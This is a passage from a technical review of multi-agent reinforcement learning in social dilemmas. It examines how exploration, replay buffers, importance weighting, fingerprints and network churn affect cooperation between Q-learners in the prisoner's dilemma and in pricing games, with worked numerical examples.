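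Weng and Lee summarise each softmax schedule by its average temperature during the first half of the 95,000 training steps. Because the temperature fell linearly, that average is three-quarters of the starting temperature plus a quarter of the final one. A higher average therefore usually means more exploration throughout training, so the experiment cannot show whether early or late exploration harms cooperation.

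Averaged over 30 random seeds, cooperation fell steadily as either the temperature or D rose. At D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high for early temperatures up to about 0.2 and dropped above that. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave almost the same curve. Changing the network's size, the discount factor, the loss function or the optimiser shifted the level of cooperation but did not stop the decline.

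The layout of the population mattered only in a small-world network, where a few long-range links connect distant agents. Cooperation there was low at every temperature. The paper's abstract says that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in its results a random network with four neighbours per agent behaved almost exactly like the grid.

Weng and Lee then found that, as exploration increased, the average action-value gap shrank towards zero while the learned values stayed within normal bounds. They conclude that training converged, but to a poor solution, because one network had to serve agents in different situations. Two further experiments test this explanation.

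In one experiment, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network, and measured the largest D at which cooperation stayed above a threshold. As exploration increased, this limit fell continuously with a single network, but with ten networks it fell at first and then partly recovered. The threshold was 55 per cent cooperation for the single network and only 15 per cent for the ten, because the grouped agents cooperated far less to begin with. The comparison can therefore show a difference in trend, but not that splitting the network produces more cooperation, and at low exploration splitting it reduced cooperation.

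Splitting the network also meant that agents could meet neighbours with different strategies, since random assignment put about nine in ten of an agent's neighbours in other groups. When all agents share one network, they follow the same strategy, so a change that favours cooperation reaches everyone at once, as in self-play. Losing this advantage may explain why the grouped agents cooperated so little.

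In the other, more informative experiment, Weng and Lee kept the single network but added signals to its input state. Adding the current temperature raised cooperation a little at low and moderate exploration but lowered it at high exploration. Adding a signal for training progress raised cooperation considerably, but only within a narrow range. With both signals, cooperation rose slightly as exploration increased, instead of falling.

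The agents still shared one network, so sharing alone cannot explain the collapse. A more likely cause is that the original network had to give a situation the same value early in training, when neighbours acted almost at random, and late in training, when they no longer did. Two independent learners also face this problem.

### Softmax when the values are close

Softmax slips become much more frequent as the action-value gap shrinks, while ε-greedy slips do not:

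| Action-value gap | Non-greedy probability, softmax at temperature 0.1 | Non-greedy probability, ε-greedy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.36 | 2.7% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 12% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 5% |

This affects how to read the collapse, because Weng and Lee kept the temperature at 0.10 when they measured cooperation. At that temperature, agents that preferred cooperation by 0.02 in every state would cooperate in only 55 per cent of rounds, the level used to define collapse for the single network. Part of the measured decline may therefore be randomness in the final test. Randomness cannot explain all of it, because shrinking gaps only push cooperation towards 50 per cent, and a lower rate requires a preference for defection in at least some states.

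For the grouped networks, the same randomness would raise the measurement. Agents that prefer defection by 0.20 cooperate in 12 per cent of rounds, and if the gap shrinks to 0.15 they cooperate in 18 per cent. This increase crosses the 15 per cent threshold, so the partial recovery at high exploration need not mean that the agents had learned a better strategy.

In an appendix, Weng and Lee repeat the test with greedy choices to try to settle the matter. However, they set the temperature to 1, when a greedy test needs a temperature close to zero. By their own formula, a temperature of 1 makes play more random, and a gap of 0.36 would produce non-greedy actions 41 per cent of the time.

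Softmax also creates a feedback loop during training that ε-greedy choice does not. Suppose two players with separate tables both follow win-stay, lose-shift in the running example, and the temperature stays at 0.1 long enough for their values to become accurate. The gap of 0.36 after CC and DD makes each player slip there 2.7 per cent of the time. Those slips reduce the gap to 0.30, which raises the slip rate to 4.5 per cent, and the gap falls to 0.27. It keeps shrinking until, after several more steps, defecting has the higher value and the players no longer follow win-stay, lose-shift. With ε-greedy choice at the same initial slip rate of 2.7 per cent, the gap falls to 0.30 and stays there.

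At a slightly lower temperature of 0.08, the softmax loop instead settles at a gap of about 0.33 and a slip rate of 1.7 per cent. A small increase in exploration can therefore end cooperation abruptly.

In the same calculation for two players, with D = 0.25 payoffs and γ = 0.99, cooperation stabilises at a temperature of 0.15 but collapses at 0.2. Cooperation among Weng and Lee's agents began to drop at an early temperature of about 0.2. The agreement may be a coincidence, because their temperature kept falling and each agent had four neighbours. Still, the calculation shows that this kind of collapse can happen without a neural network, shared or otherwise.

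### A game in which exploration helps

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), much the same team that studied the donation game, report the opposite effect in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*. They analysed games in which the players' actions change their environment. In the prosperous state of their main example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 5. Any defection moves both players to a degraded state, where they earn nothing. Each round they have a 5 per cent chance of returning, whatever they do. The discount factor is 0.9. Players know which state they are in but not who defected, so the punishment for defection comes from the change of state rather than from the other player.

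The players are separate actor–critic learners, not Q-learners. Each stores its action probabilities separately from its value estimates and adjusts the probabilities towards the better action. Exploration comes from a bonus for randomness, with weight η. At equilibrium, each player chooses by softmax with temperature η.

Geng and colleagues show results for four values of η. Solving their equilibrium equation gives these probabilities of cooperation in the prosperous state:

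| Exploration weight η | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost 100%, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | Almost 100% from every start |
| 3 | 52% or almost 100%, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | 51% from every start |

A moderate amount of exploration removes the defecting outcome, while a large amount makes play almost random. At η = 1.5, players who value defecting 1 more than cooperating still cooperate 34 per cent of the time. That much cooperation makes it more valuable to keep the environment prosperous, so the advantage of defecting falls to 0.56. Cooperation then rises to 41 per cent, which reduces the advantage further. When cooperation reaches just under 50 per cent, cooperating becomes the better action.

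The softmax loop from the running example works in the opposite direction here because a different action does better when play is noisy. When both players act at random in the stochastic game, cooperating in the prosperous state is worth about 0.1 more than defecting. In the running example, defecting is worth 0.15 more against a random opponent. Exploration therefore strengthens cooperation in the stochastic game and weakens it in the running example, even though both games have an equilibrium in which the players cooperate.

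With the exploration bonus, old advantages also lose their influence on a learner's preferences at a rate set by η, whereas without it an early advantage for one action lasts indefinitely. In another of the paper's examples, a two-state version of matching pennies, learning at γ = 0.95 was chaotic without exploration and converged at η = 0.1.

The equations assume that the learners' values are always accurate, and they average out chance, so the learners have no untested actions to discover and no unlucky runs of slips. The result therefore shows what noise and forgetting can do without the other effects of exploration. Real Q-learners are subject to all these effects at once, and an ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no degraded state that lowers the payoff from defecting.

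### Which differences could reconcile the results

Memory explains part of the disagreement. Better information undermines cooperation between players who cannot punish, but it can lead players with memory to adopt win-stay, lose-shift. Memory cannot be the full explanation, because learners with memory also stop cooperating when exploration is high.

For those learners, the timing of exploration probably matters more. In the donation-game experiment by Geng and colleagues, pairs moved from always defecting to cooperating as exploration faded, whereas Bertrand and colleagues found no cooperation in self-play when exploration stayed high. The two results are compatible if heavy exploration helps cooperation at the start but harms it when it lasts.

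Early exploration can help cooperation by replacing poor starting Q-values. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* shows this, though in a game where cooperation is not a dilemma. Two independent Q-learners started with an exploration rate ε of either 1 or 0.02 and reduced it during training. Pairs that started at 1 almost always learned to cooperate unconditionally, while most pairs that started at 0.02 learned the strategy preset in their starting Q-values.

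In a prisoner's dilemma, exploration can move a pair of agents from defection to cooperation because it gives them optimistic values, like those from pre-training against a random player. Early exploration therefore adds little if the agents start with optimistic values, but they may need it to reach cooperation if they start by always defecting.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulated populations of 100 users and 100 developers of AI systems, each with its own Q-values and no memory between games. Developers chose whether to build safe systems. Users chose among five strategies, three of which stopped using a system after it proved unsafe. When checking reduced a user's payoff by a large amount (2), developers learned to build unsafe systems at an exploration rate of ε = 0.01, but 56 per cent built safe ones at ε = 0.1.

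With the payoffs in that study, a safe developer loses 0.4 against a user who always adopts and gains 3.1 against one who reacts to unsafe behaviour. Safety therefore yields a net gain once about one user in nine is reactive. At ε = 0.1, random choice alone keeps about 6 per cent of users on the reactive strategies, roughly half the share needed. Bashir and colleagues also attribute the result to the coexistence of several user strategies. Two players have no such mixture, so the finding doesn't apply directly to them.

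### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would use two learners with separate tables, one round of memory and the payoffs of the running example. Half of the pairs would start with the values of always defect and half with those of win-stay, lose-shift. Four treatments could separate the effects that ordinary exploration combines:

- Information without noise: the players never slip, but after each round they also update the action they did not take, using the opponent's actual move.
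- Noise without information: the players slip at a fixed rate, but a player skips its own update whenever it has slipped.
- Ordinary ε-greedy exploration at the same slip rate.
- Softmax exploration, with a temperature that initially produces the same slip rate after CC.

The experimenter would vary early and late exploration independently and repeat each treatment at several learning rates. A smaller learning rate makes a run of accidental moves less likely to change a strategy, but it does not change which strategy is the best reply. After training, the experimenter would freeze the Q-tables, test them with greedy choices, and record the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting in each state. The sign of this difference would be kept so that a weak preference for cooperation is not mistaken for a weak preference for defection.

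Information without noise should end cooperation if cooperation is a by-product of untested values, but not if it is an equilibrium. If it is an equilibrium, pairs that start out cooperating should also be able to continue under noise, up to a slip rate of about 19 per cent. When the learners run long enough to switch strategies many times, the stability rule predicts that the always-defect strategy will take over from a slip rate of about 12 per cent. Under softmax exploration, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy should last at a temperature of 0.08 and fail at 0.1.

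Repeating the softmax treatment with deep Q-networks would test Weng and Lee's explanation. The two agents in each pair would share a network in one set of pairs and have separate networks in the other, with everything else the same. If both sets stop cooperating at the same temperature, the shared network is not the cause.

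## How the replay buffer changes learning against an adapting opponent

A deep Q-network with a replay buffer learns partly from old rounds, which works well as long as those rounds still describe the game. In a game between two learners, the stored rounds may be out of date because they show how the opponent acted under a strategy it may have since dropped.

### Why replay helps a single learner

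One benefit of the replay buffer is that the program can use a stored round for several updates, so a reward affects the values of earlier states without any further play, as Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. If the program draws a batch of 32 after every new round, it uses each round 32 times on average before deleting it.

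Replay also makes the batches more varied. Suppose two players follow win-stay, lose-shift and each plays the wrong move by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. They spend 96 per cent of their time in state CC, and about half of all stretches of 32 consecutive rounds contain only that state. Training on such stretches updates the network for one state many times in a row, which can distort its values for the other three. A buffer of 10,000 rounds holds about 390 that began in the other states, so they keep appearing in the training batches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that drawing examples at random makes them less correlated but not independent.

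### A worked example of stale data

Suppose an opponent has always defected and then switches permanently to win-stay, lose-shift. The learner's buffer holds the last 10,000 rounds, and each new round replaces the oldest. After t rounds against the new strategy (t ≤ 10,000), the fraction of the buffer that still comes from rounds against the old one is 1 − t/10,000.

Consider state CC in the running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, γ = 0.8). To keep the calculation simple, hold the values of the next states at their win-stay, lose-shift levels, which are 4 for CC and DD and 3.3 for CD and DC. Assume also that the program samples both actions equally often. On fresh data, cooperating leads by 0.36 (4 against 3.64). On stale data, in which the opponent defects, it trails by 0.66 (2.64 against 3.3). A network that fits the buffer's averages would hold these values:

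| Rounds since the switch | Fresh share | Cooperate after CC | Defect after CC | Lead of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.64 | 3.30 | −0.66 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 2.98 | 3.39 | −0.41 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 3.32 | 3.47 | −0.15 |
| 6,500 | 65% | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 4.00 | 3.64 | 0.36 |

The greedy action changes when about 65 per cent of the data in the buffer is new, which takes about 6,500 rounds. A tabular Q-learner with α = 0.1 that starts from the same stale values needs only ten updates of each action, or 20 visits to CC, because each update removes a tenth of the old estimate.

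These numbers are illustrative, and some of the assumptions matter. Play rarely reaches CC against an opponent that always defects, so few of the old rounds would begin there. Almost all of them began in DD, but the action values after DD are the same as after CC. A learner that still defects against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between DD and DC, so only half of the new rounds begin in DD, and the flip there takes about 7,900 rounds. The tabular learner also loses some of its advantage. If it cooperates on only 5 per cent of its visits to DD, it needs about 520 rounds, which is still about 15 times faster. If the values of the next states also had to adjust to the mixed data, the required share of new rounds would rise from 65 to about 76 per cent.

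If the opponent instead switches from win-stay, lose-shift to always defecting, the estimated value of cooperating falls below that of defecting once 35 per cent of the data in the buffer is new. Under the original assumptions, the buffer therefore delays learning to cooperate almost twice as long as it delays learning to stop cooperating.

The same slowness protects a learned strategy from the opponent's mistakes. Three badly timed mistakes can end win-stay, lose-shift in tabular Q-learning, but they hardly change the average over a large buffer. Replay should therefore lengthen spells of both cooperation and defection, which would make a short simulation an even less reliable guide to the share of time spent in each over the long run.

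### How mixed data can make cooperation look better

Stale data can also favour cooperation, even between learners that cannot punish. Suppose two memoryless players cooperated for 5,000 rounds and then defected for 5,000, each slipping 5 per cent of the time. One player's buffer shows these average rewards:

| Rounds in the buffer | Cooperating earned | Defecting earned |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 of mutual cooperation | 0.76 | 0.955 |
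| 5,000 of mutual defection | 0.04 | 0.145 |
| All 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.19 |

On average, defecting earned more than cooperating in each period, but cooperating earned far more over the whole buffer. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because 95 per cent of the player's cooperative moves date from the period when the opponent was also cooperating. A network trained on the whole buffer would assign a higher value to cooperating, so the player would return to it.

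The result resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza found in tabular Q-learners, but the mechanism is different. In their learners, the value of the rarely used action was out of date, whereas with a buffer, both actions' values cover the same 10,000 rounds and the error comes from pooling a cooperative period with a defecting one. A learner that remembers the last round is less exposed to this error, because the states CC and DD mostly separate the two periods. For memoryless deep Q-networks, however, replay could produce cooperation for reasons unrelated to equilibrium.

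### Importance weights and fingerprints

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard remedies in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier researchers had kept their buffers short or turned replay off, which lost much of the benefit of replay.

Importance weighting changes how much each stored round counts in training. The program records how likely the other agents' actions were when the round took place. On replay, it multiplies the round's loss by the probability of those actions under the agents' current strategies, divided by the recorded probability. In the worked example with a slip rate of 5 per cent, a stored defection after CC gets a weight of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, because the opponent now rarely defects there. A stored cooperation, which was a slip at the time, gets 0.95/0.05 = 19. The weighted old rounds give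 the correct cooperation rate of 95 per cent.

A fingerprint is extra information added to the network's input. Foerster and colleagues used the training iteration number and the current exploration rate. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training, so the old rounds no longer contradict the new ones.

They tested both methods in the video game StarCraft, with teams of three or five marines against an equal number controlled by the game's own program. Each marine was a separate learner that saw only its surroundings, and the whole team received the same reward. The exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500 of 2,500 training episodes. Some agents had an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 128 units, and others had a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of what it has observed.

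Agents without replay did worst in every task. Once exploration became rare, their networks overfitted to the greedy strategy and performed badly whenever a random action took them elsewhere. Plain replay avoided the worst results even though its data were stale. With ordinary networks, importance weights improved on it slightly and fingerprints improved on it greatly, but combining the two brought no further gain. Recurrent networks gained less, and nothing in the three-marine task, because they could already infer roughly when in training a round had taken place from how random the play looked. A player in the prisoner's dilemma that sees only the last pair of actions has little such information, so a fingerprint should be more useful to it. Weng and Lee gave their 900 agents, which shared one buffer, fingerprints in the form of temperature and training-progress signals.

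The weights become more extreme as exploration fades. At a slip rate of 1 per cent, the weights in the worked example are about 0.01 and 99, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one old round in a hundred. Foerster and colleagues also found that as ε fell, most weights dropped to about ε or below, and few rounds contributed much to learning. They limited each weight to between 0.01 and 2, which reduces the variance but introduces a bias. In the worked example, the limit lowers the cooperation rate estimated from the old rounds from 95 to 67 per cent, barely above the 65 per cent at which cooperating becomes the better action.

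The problem grows when a target covers several rounds, because the weights multiply. Five rounds with a weight of 19 each have a joint weight of about 2.5 million. *NashDreamer* (2026), which replays whole games, notes that the variance also grows with the size of the buffer, since older rounds were played with strategies further from the current ones.

However, correcting for the opponent's changes doesn't always matter. *DiffNash* (2026) tested importance weights in a game where firms choose how much to produce. Weighting by the opponents' actions hardly affected convergence, though it cut the number of network evaluations by about a third. The algorithm was very different from a deep Q-network, so this is only weak evidence that stale opponent data may do little harm in some games.

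Importance weights also require the opponent's action probabilities, which independent learners normally don't know. An experimenter who runs both programs can look them up, but a firm can't do this for its rival. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that most improved replay methods assume centralised training. A fingerprint requires less information, because each player knows how long it has been training and, if both follow the same schedule, the opponent's exploration rate.

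### Leniency and hysteresis

Other researchers have made learners respond less strongly to bad outcomes. Hysteretic Q-learning uses the normal learning rate α for updates that raise a value and a smaller rate β for updates that lower it. Omidshafiei and colleagues extended this method to deep networks and combined it with a concurrent buffer, from which all the agents replay the same stretches of play at the same time.

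Palmer and Bloembergen (2017), in *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, store a leniency value with each round in the replay buffer. This value is the probability that the agent will ignore the round if learning from it would lower a Q-value. Leniency starts high and falls as the agent meets similar situations again, so a partner's early mistakes do little lasting damage. They first used leniency to decide which rounds entered the buffer, but this led to poor results.

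All of this work concerns team games, in which every player receives the same reward. A low reward there often means that a partner was exploring, so it makes sense for the learner to give that reward less weight. In the prisoner's dilemma, a low reward may instead mean that the opponent is exploiting the learner.

In the running example, an ordinary learner prefers cooperating after CC only if the opponent cooperates there at least 65 per cent of the time. For a hysteretic learner with β at a tenth of α, the threshold is about 15 per cent. In the buffer example, the hysteretic learner would therefore respond to the opponent's switch to win-stay, lose-shift after about 1,500 rounds instead of 6,500. If the opponent switched the other way, to always defect, the learner would go on cooperating for about 8,500 rounds instead of 3,500. Cooperation between two hysteretic learners would be weak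 evidence of an equilibrium, since each tolerates defections that an accurate learner would not.

Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied team games with hysteretic and lenient agents, which give less weight to worse-than-expected outcomes. They found that these agents settled on inferior strategies when they had to make an irrevocable choice without seeing each other. Their algorithm discards whole episodes whose total reward falls outside a range estimated from successful coordination. A prisoner's dilemma player that discarded its worst episodes could lose the evidence that it was being exploited.

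### Averaging many rounds without stale data

The nearest direct evidence on the two-player dilemma comes from Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. They studied two separate tabular learners with one round of memory and varied how many rounds each learner averages before it changes its strategy. The learners used Expected SARSA, which differs from Q-learning only in that its target uses the average value of the next state's actions, weighted by how often the learner takes them, instead of the highest value.

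Each learner keeps its strategy fixed for K rounds, then averages the recorded results and updates its values with learning rate α. At K = 1, this reduces to ordinary learning after every round. With an infinite K, chance disappears and each learner sees the exact average effect of each action. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) points out that Q-learning with infinite batches reproduces best-response dynamics, in which each player moves straight to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Barfuss and Meylahn use the same dynamics as their limiting case with α = 1.

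| What each update uses | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages, full step | α = 1 | At most 1.6% of starting strategy pairs lead to win-stay, lose-shift |
| Exact averages, partial step | α and ε below 0.1 | At most 40–50% of starting values lead to win-stay, lose-shift |
| Batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds | α = 0.3, ε = 0.1 | Over 80% of pairs reach it, in about 100,000 rounds |
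| Single rounds | α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 | Pairs end up cooperating almost always, after about a million rounds |

The figure of 1.6 per cent corresponds to four of the 256 pairs of strategies. The noise left in a finite batch roughly doubled the share of cooperative pairs, so more accurate information produced less cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands this noise better than the other equilibria. In the batch runs, the shares of always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share of win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. This fits their suggestion, although they offer no formal theory of the fluctuations.

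Even a batch of 4,096 rounds gives noisy estimates for rarely visited states, because they depend on very few observations. Two players whose greedy action is always to defect, exploring with ε = 0.1, reach CC only about ten times in such a batch, and each tries cooperating there about once every two batches.

Larger batches didn't consistently help or hurt cooperation when Barfuss and Meylahn tried sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 with several learning and exploration rates. When both rates were 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 quickly led to high cooperation. High exploration (ε = 0.3) kept cooperation low.

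A batch of this kind resembles a replay buffer because both base an update on many stored rounds, so a single slip has little influence. But both players keep their strategies fixed while filling a batch and start a new one after each update, so every round in a batch reflects the opponent's current strategy. A replay buffer mixes rounds from different strategies and reuses each round many times. The experiment shows that players can cooperate when each update averages thousands of current rounds, but it did not test updates that include stale ones.

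### Buffer size and convergence time in a pricing game

*Computational Performance of Deep Reinforcement Learning to find Nash Equilibria* (Graf, Zobernig and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of the replay buffer. Its algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains one network to estimate values and another to choose an action from a continuous range. Two firms offered prices in an auction. In one version, either firm could serve the entire market, so the only equilibrium was for both to charge their marginal cost of 20.

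| Buffer size (rounds) | Time to converge, fastest of ten runs |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | Over 100,000 rounds |
| 5,000 | About 50,000 rounds |
| 500 | About 20,000 rounds |
| 256 or 129 | Approached marginal cost quickly but did not reliably stay there |

Graf and colleagues explain that large buffers keep records of early successes at high prices, so the firms undercut each other only in tiny steps. With very small buffers, the firms lose the evidence that leaving the equilibrium is costly, and they start to drift away from it when they explore again.

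Convergence time grew less than proportionally with buffer size. Convergence took more than two buffer lengths with the largest buffer, about ten with a 5,000-round buffer and about 40 with a 500-round buffer, so stale data cannot have been the only thing slowing it. How quickly exploration declined also mattered. The reported times are from the fastest runs and don't show how much runs varied.

In a second version, neither firm could serve the whole market alone. Runs with a buffer of 50,000 often converged after about 5,000 rounds, long before the buffer was full. In equilibrium, one firm charges the price cap and the other charges well below it, and the firms can reach this outcome without a long price war. A large buffer may therefore do the most harm when each player has to follow the other through many small changes.

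The agents in the first version converged to competitive prices, but a large buffer slowed their learning and kept prices high for longer. Someone who stopped such a run after 50,000 rounds could mistake slow learning for collusion.

### What a test with deep Q-networks should vary

Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the team algorithm QMIX learned more stably with a buffer of 5,000 episodes than with 20,000. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no such harm from a large buffer in games such as liar's dice, even when the buffer was 64 times the size of the newest batch. However, the second paper's algorithm used replay only to train its value estimates, and the games were purely competitive.

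If small buffers work better against an adapting opponent, the opponent's changes may not be the cause. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) notes that small buffers also beat large ones in some Atari games, which have only one learner. Old data can also be useful, since an opponent may return to an earlier strategy. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) trains an agent against stored versions of past opponents. When both the stored opponents and some added noise were removed, results varied more between runs, but average performance stayed close.

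Work from 2025 and 2026 offers very little on deep Q-networks in matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Buffer sizes differ enormously between papers, but researchers seem to choose one size and not vary it. Son and colleagues empty the buffer after every update, while Bertrand and colleagues use one that holds a million transitions. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) lists a single size, 10,000, for its pricing agents, which train for a million rounds. If exploration there decays as e^(−βt) with the listed β of 0.000004, it falls by only 4 per cent over the rounds held in the buffer. Those rounds would then be badly out of date only if the opponent's greedy strategy had changed.

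Ordinary tuning may miss the problem of outdated replay data. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) selects learning rates and discount factors based on how fast an agent converges against a rival whose price never changes. Because that rival never adapts, old data in the buffer stays as accurate as new data.

A proper test would use two deep Q-networks, each with its own buffer and one round of memory, and would vary the buffer size from a few hundred rounds to a million. The number of updates per round should stay fixed, so that the effect of buffer size is not confused with the effect of a change in training. The test should also vary the sampling rule, comparing uniform draws, draws that favour recent rounds, importance weights and fingerprints. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) proposes a newer method,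 which prioritises stored rounds in a way that adapts to changes in the environment. The method improved performance by 11.54 per cent over earlier replay methods on simulated control tasks, but those tasks involved only a single agent.

Matrix games also allow a control that would be impractical in StarCraft. Before each update, the experimenter can replace every stored opponent action with a fresh draw from the opponent's current strategy, then recompute the reward and the next state. The buffer keeps its size and the learner's own actions, but its information about the opponent is current. Any difference in learning between this buffer and an ordinary one of the same size must then come from stale data, and any remaining effect of buffer size must have another cause. Repeating the comparison with a table of Q-values instead of a network would separate the effects of the buffer from those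 of the network.

The control should also be run on memoryless pairs. If these pairs cooperate only because their buffers mix two periods, replacing the old actions should make them defect, while pairs that follow win-stay, lose-shift should keep cooperating.

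## What a neural network changes in stability and speed

Most of the theory about Q-learners in social dilemmas concerns agents that store their Q-values in a table, while many of the agents that researchers now train use neural networks. In the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, the two kinds of agent could behave identically, because a network with exactly one weight for each of the eight Q-values is equivalent to a table, and a larger network can hold the same eight values. If two DQNs settle on strategies that two tabular learners do not, the cause must be how the networks learn.

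### Values that feed on themselves

Deep Q-learning combines three features, known as the deadly triad, that together can make its value estimates grow without bound. The first is bootstrapping, in which each target contains the learner's own estimate for the next state. The second is off-policy data, in which the stored actions differ from the greedy ones used in the targets. The third is function approximation, in which several values depend on the same weights.

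Suppose a network gives one state the value w and the next state the value 2w, and moving from one to the other earns nothing. With γ = 0.8, the target for the first state is 0.8 × 2w = 1.6w. If w is positive, this target is higher than the estimate, so the program raises w, which raises the target too. Repeated updates make w grow without limit, even if the true value is zero. Updates in the second state could pull w down, but off-policy data may include too few visits to that state. A table does not have this problem because it stores the two values separately.

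Runaway values seem to be rare in these games. Mellgren (2020), in *Tacit collusion with deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a DQN against a copy of itself in a pricing game for 3.5 million rounds and saw no divergence. A more common problem is that the greedy actions keep changing while the values stay within normal bounds.

### An update in CC that changes the action in DD

The running example (T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0, γ = 0.8) shows how this can happen in the simplest network that differs from a table. The network has one weight for each of the eight values and one shared weight per action, which it adds to that action's value in all four states.

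A player with this network follows win-stay, lose-shift. Its estimate for cooperating after DD is still rising towards 4 and has reached 3.70, just above its estimate of 3.64 for defecting. After CC, the opponent defects by mistake while the player cooperates. The target is 0 + 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.64, so the player's estimate of 4 for cooperating after CC is 1.36 too high. With a step size of 0.05, the program lowers both weights behind that estimate by 0.068.

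| Q-value | Before the slip | After it, in a table (α = 0.1) | After it, in the network | Network after two replayed rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after CC | 4.00 | 3.864 | 3.864 | 3.890 |
| Defect after CC | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Cooperate after DD | 3.70 | 3.70 | **3.632** | 3.645 |
| Defect after DD | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.64 |

The table and the network respond identically in CC. But the shared weight also lowers the network's value for cooperating after DD, so defecting now has the higher value there. The player has switched from win-stay, lose-shift to grim trigger without any new experience of DD.

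This also changes the opponent's environment. Both players defect in the round after the slip (DD), and in the next round the opponent cooperates alone. Its target for cooperating after DD drops from 4 to 2.64, so its strategy may change next.

The last column shows that a small update can undo the switch. If the program happens to draw two stored rounds of mutual cooperation while the target network still values CC at 4, the shared weight rises by about 0.013 and the player returns to win-stay, lose-shift. The switch and its reversal would not have happened with the full gap of 0.36 after DD, because shared weights are most disruptive where two actions are nearly tied.

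### How often greedy actions flip

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured such flips in single agents that played 15 Atari video games by comparing the greedy actions before and after one network update. The greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states per update in a standard DQN variant, and in about 6 per cent in a very different agent with a recurrent network. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000.

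Much of this change serves no purpose. In the game Pong, about 5 per cent of greedy actions still changed with every update after the agent had stopped improving. To find the cause, Schaul and colleagues altered one part of the training at a time:

| Change to the training | Effect on churn |
|---|---|
| Data from a fixed strategy, so that the data no longer shift | Remains high |
| Targets from actual returns, without bootstrapping | Remains high |
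| A linear function in place of the deep network | Falls sharply |
| An algorithm that widens the action-value gaps | Falls substantially |

The first row matters most for games between two learners. If churn persists when the data come from an unchanging source, a DQN should also show some churn against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Schaul and colleagues think churn requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a very noisy learning process. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) adds that unintended changes in values and actions reinforce each other as training continues.

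The Atari percentages will not apply to a game with four states, but the same mechanism can operate there. Players who follow win-stay, lose-shift rarely visit DD, so many training batches contain no example from it, but each of those batches can still change the network's values for DD.

A flip is also likely to do more harm in the prisoner's dilemma than in Atari games. In many Atari states, several actions have the same effect, so an agent can switch among them without losing points. In the prisoner's dilemma, every flip in a state that the players visit changes the opponent's reward and the next state.

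Churn also complicates the argument about how exploration ends. Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after the first 2 per cent of training, and in many games the agent still learned well because its constantly changing greedy actions kept its behaviour varied. When they also made it act on a rarely updated copy of the network, performance often collapsed. Tabular learners that stop exploring leave the values of unvisited states unchanged, but DQNs that keep training after they stop exploring also change those values. Setting ε to zero therefore need not preserve the strategies that two DQNs hold at that point.

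### Oscillation without a second learner

A single learner in a fixed environment can keep switching strategies, so the same behaviour in two DQNs is not necessarily caused by the game. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) showed this in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, using a problem with two states and two actions. Their learner had a replay buffer and a target network, but used a linear function with two weights instead of a neural network. They chose the function so that one setting of the weights gave the optimal values exactly.

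Three runs started from the same weights, with a greedy policy that was already optimal. One converged to the optimal policy, another converged to an inferior one, and the third kept oscillating between two inferior policies. In a second example, the learner reliably ended up with the worst of the four possible policies. When the values are stored in a table, by contrast, they provably converge to the optimal values.

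The policy can chatter because ε-greedy choice changes abruptly. While the greedy policy stays the same, the average update moves the weights towards one fixed point. When the weights cross a boundary and another action becomes greedy, the data change and the average update suddenly points towards a different fixed point. If the average updates on both sides point towards the boundary, the weights stay there and the policy chatters between the two greedy policies. With a fixed rule for choosing actions, this sudden change doesn't occur.

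Banchio and Mantegazza used the same mathematics to find a rest point of the same type for two memoryless tabular learners. In their case, the opponent's reaction pushed the values back to the boundary, whereas here the shared weights do. Chattering between two strategies is therefore not proof of either strategic interaction or a faulty network.

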